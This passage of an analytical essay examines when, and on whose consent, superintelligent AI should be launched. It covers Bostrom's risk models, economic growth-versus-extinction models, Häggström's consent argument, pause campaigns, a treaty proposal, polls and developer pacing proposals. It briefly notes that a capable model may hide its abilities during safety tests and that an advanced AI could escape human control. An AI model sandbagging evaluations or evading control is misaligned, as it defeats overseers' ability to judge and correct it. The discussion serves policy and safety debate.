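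He then separates development time from any pause before wide use. He expects safety research to speed up once engineers have the finished system to study, and to slow down again after a year or two as they run out of easier problems. A pause is therefore most useful just after the system is finished, and in many of his scenarios the best length is between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth developing the system faster to reach this productive period sooner.

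Safety tests would let developers adjust the length of the pause, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. But the tests in his model usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to hold back a failing system that they spent years building.

If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence to be launched. Bostrom supposes we learn that such medical advances will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch, since most people would live to see it. Critics complain that he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because the case for hurrying depends on there being no safer way to save the same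 people.

### The invented case

In the invented case, waiting ten years halves the 2 percent risk of killing everyone and so avoids 80 million expected deaths. But about 620 million people will die of ordinary causes during those ten years, at a rate of 170,000 a day. If the technology would prevent nearly all of these deaths, waiting allows almost eight times as many deaths as it avoids. A narrow person-affecting view would exclude the few who are children born during the delay, but this does not change the result.

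Bostrom's formula gives the same answer, since with a risk that halves every ten years, it favors waiting only if the risk today is above about 26 percent. Using the real death rate for the coming decade would lower this threshold to roughly 10 percent, still well above 2 percent. On the total view, however, waiting is better because it gains 100 trillion lives in expectation.

The person-affecting answer depends heavily on what the technology can do. If we count deaths, the technology has to prevent about 13 percent of ordinary deaths to justify launching now. But people killed by the launch would lose about 40 years each, even without any new medicine, while a drug that saves a 75-year-old from a heart attack may give her only ten more years. If each person the technology saves gains ten years, it has to prevent just over half of all ordinary deaths. A cure for one common cancer would fall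 far short of that, and a technology that only made people richer would fall even further short.

Slow distribution would not weaken the case for launching now in the same way. If treatments took fifteen years to reach most patients, they would take that long whether the launch came now or later, so waiting would still mean about ten more years of deaths.

### The old and the young

People of different ages have conflicting interests that these totals don't show. In the invented case, waiting improves a person's chance of surviving the launch by one percentage point. Someone who cares only about her own survival should therefore prefer to wait only if her chance of dying from something else in the meantime is below about 1 percent. At the death rates Bostrom cites, that chance is 0.5 to 0.8 percent for a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, so she does slightly better by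 waiting. A man of 80 may have an even chance of dying within ten years. He has a 98 percent chance of surviving a launch now, but less than a 50 percent chance of surviving both the wait and a later launch.

Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Many people also hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody worse off, and he takes this as another reason to launch sooner. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

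It is less clear that the old are worse off than the young, since they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom imagines a single dose of a treatment and two people, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without it or live to 50 with it. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived for less time so far, and suggests comparing whole lifespans instead.

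Someone might instead think that about seventy years is a full life, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, an early launch would risk a great loss for the young and offer the old very little, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which the new medicine might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up no more than a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

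The study shows that many old people value their lives highly, but this does not settle what is fair. An 80-year-old can have strong reasons to want more life and still have a weaker claim to it than a child who might never grow up. If so, it seems unfair to raise the child's risk of death for the older person's sake, at least when waiting would be better for the child.

Another danger is that the wait never ends. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to delay it another few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he worries about it more if one company or international body controls the decision.

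### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. In the simple model, a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone scores the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find such a plan monstrous. Anyone who cares about later generations should think the launch is even worse, because the plan leaves survivors who could have children.

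Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal fates. The point about inequality is weak, since it seems better for some people to survive than for everyone to die. The distinction between killing and allowing progress may excuse a government that fails to stop a launch, but it is a weaker excuse for the developer who carries out the launch.

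The invented case may be closer to a vaccine that kills a few of the children who receive it, and many of us accept such a vaccine. But before anyone knows which children will die, the vaccine is in every child's interest, whereas the healthy 20-year-old would be slightly safer if the developer delayed the launch.

The model also leaves out much of what living people want. Bostrom does consider their love for each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He does not count her hopes for grandchildren not yet born, or her wish for humanity to continue after her. Samuel Scheffler's thought experiments about the end of the world suggest that such wishes are strong.

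Even moderate concern for later generations makes a large difference. In the case where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19.

The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient decides whether to have the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would find it absurd even to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

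Bostrom has answered a similar criticism by saying that his analysis can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. This is reasonable, since a surgeon also explains the odds before the patient decides. But then the comparison does not by itself justify taking the risk on someone's behalf, though it can explain why they might want to take it.

Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations from the calculation and leaves them for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers will draw. Other critics point out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have risked everyone's life on a poor chance of immortality, and we might never have been born.

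Bostrom has said he does not endorse this view as the whole truth, but considers it part of a more plausible ethics and therefore worth working out. He also argues, correctly, that governments care much more about their present citizens than about all the people who might ever live. But it does not follow that they care nothing about posterity. A government that spends little on nuclear waste would still think it terrible if nobody were alive in 2200. The paper states that its models alone do not support any particular policy.

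### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists studied a similar choice before Bostrom did, but they mostly treated wealth as the benefit. In 2016 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which each new discovery carries some chance of catastrophe. In this model, it is best to stop at some level of technology if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones considers how long to keep using an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends largely on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

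How much extinction risk is worth taking for greater wealth depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about five times what a person consumes in a year. Suppose AI would make everyone a hundred times richer but carried a single risk of extinction at the start. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, a risk of up to 48 percent is worth taking. If each doubling instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was, the limit is about 17 percent, and even infinite wealth would barely raise it.

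*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar result for an extinction risk that builds up as the economy grows. When the value of extra consumption falls faster than in the 48 percent case, a planner should tolerate very little of this risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth.

This limit does not apply in the same way to longer lives, because a rich person can still enjoy another healthy year. By Bostrom's simple method, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent even if nobody became richer. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also reduce deaths. The case against delay is therefore much stronger for a technology that cures diseases than for one that mainly produces more goods.

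Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether slowing technology reduces the risk of extinction at all. They first suppose that the risk each year depends on how advanced our technology is. If we have nuclear weapons but no way to make them safe, advancing faster then means spending less time in that dangerous stage. If no later stage is safe, we will eventually go extinct however fast we advance. Halting technology wouldn't prevent this either. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

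Technological growth might become safer over time because richer societies spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner had already argued. In the model, the risk first rises with new technology and later falls, but it falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer. This assumption, which makes Jones's planner cautious about growth, is therefore also a reason to expect that growth will eventually make people safer.

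The benefit of hurrying is small in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, which starts with a risk of 0.1 percent a year today and a 65 percent chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a December 2025 version, they conclude more cautiously that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may well be high, but that growth beyond that rate increases the total risk.

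In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology, because speeding it up may raise the risk now and lower it only later. This seems to reverse Bostrom's position, since he found reasons to hurry by ignoring the long term. They disagree mainly because Bostrom counts the lives that new medicine would save, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out of their model.

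Their argument also does not cover every kind of danger. The risk in the invented case comes from introducing a technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress may increase or reduce such risks. If every launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens, speed makes no difference. If safety improves with time, regardless of how fast technology advances, speeding up can greatly increase the risk, and in one case they describe, it makes catastrophe certain. The invented case is closer to the situation where safety improves with time, because waiting ten years halves the risk.

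They also say their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, was criticized for treating safety policy as a single decision for the whole world. A commenter on that paper attributes the criticism to the researcher Carl Shulman. It also applies to the newer version, which assumes that someone sets the best policy. In practice, competing companies and governments decide separately, and each may hope the others will pay for safety. A richer world could therefore remain dangerous for much longer than the model predicts.

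## Who may decide whether advanced AI is built? 2023 to 2026

Bostrom's models may help people work out when they would want superintelligence launched, but they don't settle who gets to decide. Campaigners who want AI companies to hold back first made a demand about safety and later added one about public agreement.

### From a pause to public buy-in

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), the letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said that nobody should develop powerful AI without good reason to think its effects would be positive and its risks manageable,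 and that developers should be more confident of this when the possible effects are larger. This second condition resembles the sliding burden of proof in the Maastricht Principles.

The letter also objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies before. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies kept training more powerful models.

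In October 2025 the institute organised a much shorter statement with a stronger demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" for lifting the ban. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both the left and the right.

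A developer who proved that a system was safe would have met the main demand of the 2023 letter. The 2025 statement also requires public buy-in, so the public could still refuse, perhaps because they did not want machines to do most of the work. One signatory explains in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but only some will share the gains. Hansson's test for an acceptable risk, that it belongs to a fair system which benefits the person exposed, supports this complaint.

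The statement does not define buy-in. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a vote in the US Congress or the agreement of most countries, and these tests could easily produce different results.

Neither text mentions people not yet born, who cannot give or refuse their buy-in. The statement's preamble, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists dangers such as economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and control, and possibly human extinction.

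### The driver who asks first

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, and the bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would of course say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release its GPT-5 model. He thinks Altman has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver, for three reasons. The driver knows the odds, while nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new AI model. Much more is at stake with AI, for good and ill. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the 8 billion people he might endanger.

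The point about the stakes is open to doubt, because the possible benefits of AI are also much greater than saving five minutes. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine would say that the taxi is going to hospital and that some of the passengers will die if it arrives late. Even in that case, the driver ought to ask the passengers first.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this doesn't prove that the risk was acceptable. Throwing a brick off a tall building is reckless even if nobody is below. Häggström's own example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and they were right, but their 1946 report still called for more work on the question.

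### How much risk, and how often

Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He would ignore a probability of one in 10³⁰, but at one in a million the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He takes that figure seriously but is reluctant to forbid a launch on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

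The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us name the highest probability of extinction we would accept in return for continued AI development. He calls this a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name a Faust parameter for himself. He thinks the current risk is in double digits and that developers have to show it is small before they release anything.

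He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If every new model has an independent 2 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98^35, or about 49 percent. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. The risks are probably not independent, since surviving one model is some evidence about the next if the two are similar. A company cannot keep the total within any limit by itself while its rivals also release models, so someone would have to set a limit for all of them.

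A Faust parameter is also personal, so Aaronson can accept a 2 percent risk only for himself. Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than a veto for everyone. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, but in 2025 he saw neither. He thinks companies need this consent even if AI kills nobody, because their success would transform the labour market and most of the rest of society.

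Informing voters would be difficult, partly because developers' own safety tests are, in Häggström's view, unreliable. Testers cannot try every situation, and a capable model may hide its abilities during a test. Testers also have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe to use.

### Whether distant generations are a detour

Häggström still sees a good deal of merit in longtermism. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths, instead of 8,000 if only people alive today count. But he now considers this argument an "impractical detour". Many people dispute whether possible lives should count, and he sees no reason to argue about people a million years from now if AI may kill everyone by 2030.

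Leaving out future generations is sensible if the danger is as large and as near as Häggström believes, but it makes long delays harder to justify. When Bostrom counted only people now alive, a launch with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year was worth postponing for just eight months. Häggström could reply that the people at risk are entitled to refuse the launch, whatever the best date may be. His case for restraint would then depend more on consent than on the number of deaths.

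Consent from the living may also not be enough when a choice is permanent. Suppose a large majority of the world's people vote to hand all important decisions irreversibly to an AI system. The system is safe, no one dies, and the vote meets any reasonable standard of public buy-in. Later generations would still inherit a world they could not govern. On Thompson's view that each generation holds democratic control in trust for the next, the voters would have given away something that was not theirs. It is hard to explain what is wrong here by appealing only to present people.

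### Whose consent, and to what

Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a letter has agreed at most to that service, not to the training of the chatbot's successor, and giving up the chatbot would not protect her from the successor. This weakens a reply that a developer might make to Häggström, that many millions of people already use its products.

However, people's silence about advanced AI does not mean they refuse it. Most have never had to say whether they want it built, and some may badly want the cures it could bring. A developer could add that elected governments have heard the warnings and let the work continue. Häggström would reply that those governments did not win their elections on this issue. That is true, but it is also true of almost every technology, and few would have passed his test.

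Even an ideal election would bind only one country. The leading American companies are subject to American law, and Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If Americans voted to go ahead, they would expose everyone else to the risk, and if they voted to stop, companies in China could continue. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

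Companies also influence which options people consider. *The Compulsory Imaginary* analyses essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in 2024. Both men presented advanced AI as the next stage of history, so they hardly raised the possibility of a slower pace or of other people being in charge. Governments have long promoted such visions too, but they have to answer to voters. The paper does not examine whether the essays persuaded readers. By late 2026, both men were arguing publicly about the right pace.

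Some critics think the debate is about the wrong harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known critique of large language models. Within days of the 2023 letter, they replied that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted rules to make companies open about their systems and accountable for the results. Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations about extinction for a similar reason.

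Talk of a future superintelligence can draw attention away from harm that chatbots have already done, but the two concerns are largely compatible. An inspector with access to a company's systems could look for both kinds of harm, and a child-safety group is among the non-profits asking a Californian court to freeze the development of more capable models.

### A treaty led by two governments

The most common practical objection to holding back AI is that rivals will carry on developing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

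ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown short of a halt would probably shrink the country's lead over China but not eliminate it. Chinese companies would also slow down, since they would have less American progress to learn from. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. A complete halt in one country is harder to defend in this way, because a rival that keeps going will eventually catch up.

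*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a worldwide halt. The proposal assumes that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligent system safe goals, that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that inspectors can find the thousands of expensive chips that advanced training requires.

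The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would limit the number of arithmetical operations that a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could do as they liked.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

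Enforcement would be intrusive. Anyone who owned more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers train more capable AI on the same chips, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. It could impose sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

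Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still support it because they think racing is more dangerous, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

The halt might last for decades, and many people who could have benefited from the technology would die in that time. Two governments, one of which does not hold competitive national elections, would at first have the power to change the rules. If a launch needs public agreement because it affects people who have no say, a worldwide ban seems to need it too. However, later generations could reverse a ban, unlike an extinction.

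### When a state would stop for its own sake

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to examine whether a moratorium could ever be in rival states' own interest. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and the statement.

In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that gets there first and safely scores 1. In the harshest version, a state that loses to a safe rival scores 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose *C*. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, in the main example from 50 to 82 percent against an equally capable rival that pauses.

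If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

where *W* is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), *B* is the boost from racing (1.5 in the main example) and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. For two equal states, the threshold is about 1.6. By a similar formula, a state should pause even while its rival races if *C* is above about 8.9.

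Evenly matched states therefore both race if they rate the harm of the catastrophe below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. If the winner gets only 70 percent of the advantage, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

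On this scale, where complete defeat by a rival is 0 and victory is 1, most people would presumably put the death of everyone below −9. If governments agreed and believed in the 15 percent risk, the model implies that equal rivals would already have stopped. The more likely explanation for why they have not is that governments do not believe the risk is that high, or that they give more weight to the next election than the model allows.

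The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, more slowly but without any risk. A real pause might only reduce the risk, which would make pausing less attractive. The model also leaves out the difficulty of checking whether the other side is cheating, and treats each state as a single person who decides once. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

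They argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety among other evidence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his administration has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If the two countries are in the range where trust matters, such contacts could make a real difference.

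The model requires no duty to future generations, because the states in it care only about their own survival, prosperity and position. Adding such a duty would raise *C* and so make a pause easier to justify.

### Opinion polls

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said it was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The sponsors of the 2025 statement had earlier reported that 64 percent of Americans agreed with it and 5 percent supported the status quo.

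These answers make it difficult for a developer to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the present pace, but they give much weaker support to any particular ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want stricter tests, a short delay or a complete stop, and may change her mind if she hears that a delay would postpone a cure or help a rival country. People who worry about extinction may still care more about other things, as the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey did.

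The American midterm elections of November 2026 did not settle the matter either. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that large Democratic gains could lead to new safety rules, while President Trump opposes broad restrictions. But voters chose their representatives for many reasons, and people in other countries had no vote.

### What the developers have offered

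In 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the public should decide democratically on the limits and goals of very powerful AI systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company said this had a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

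On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued that even an AI system with the right values could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. They therefore wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman added that society will have to decide how large a gap it is comfortable with.

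This comes close to the idea behind public buy-in, because it implies that people could reasonably refuse even a well-designed system. But the proposal gives the public no way to refuse. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal relies on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. It also does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

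OpenAI suggested basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Developers can make a model much more capable in the second stage, when it learns from rewards, without improving its predictions of text.

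IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but scored 137 on an index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate prediction scores, and that limiting only the first stage of training would push them to rely more on rewards, which can teach models to behave badly. He would combine several measures, including ability tests and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

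In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates from freely available models that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial slowdown, but far short of the prohibition the 2025 statement calls for.

Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, which leaves that judgement to Anthropic. But he also wants a law that, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, would let regulators block the training or use of a model that passed certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model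 to develop its successor.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The blog concedes that the company's stock market filing also mentions a delay, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk is a reason to believe Anthropic, but it gives no one else control over the delay.

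Some members of Congress want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

| Measure | Who decides whether development may continue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Anthropic |
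| Altman and Brockman's common limits | AI companies, by agreement |
| Amodei's proposed law | Regulators, within rules set by Congress |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Congress |

Only the last two would give anyone outside the companies the power to stop development, and neither is law. Under Amodei's plan, that power would belong to regulators who answer to American voters. People in other countries would have to rely on those regulators' judgement. None of his five principles provides for anyone to represent people not yet born.
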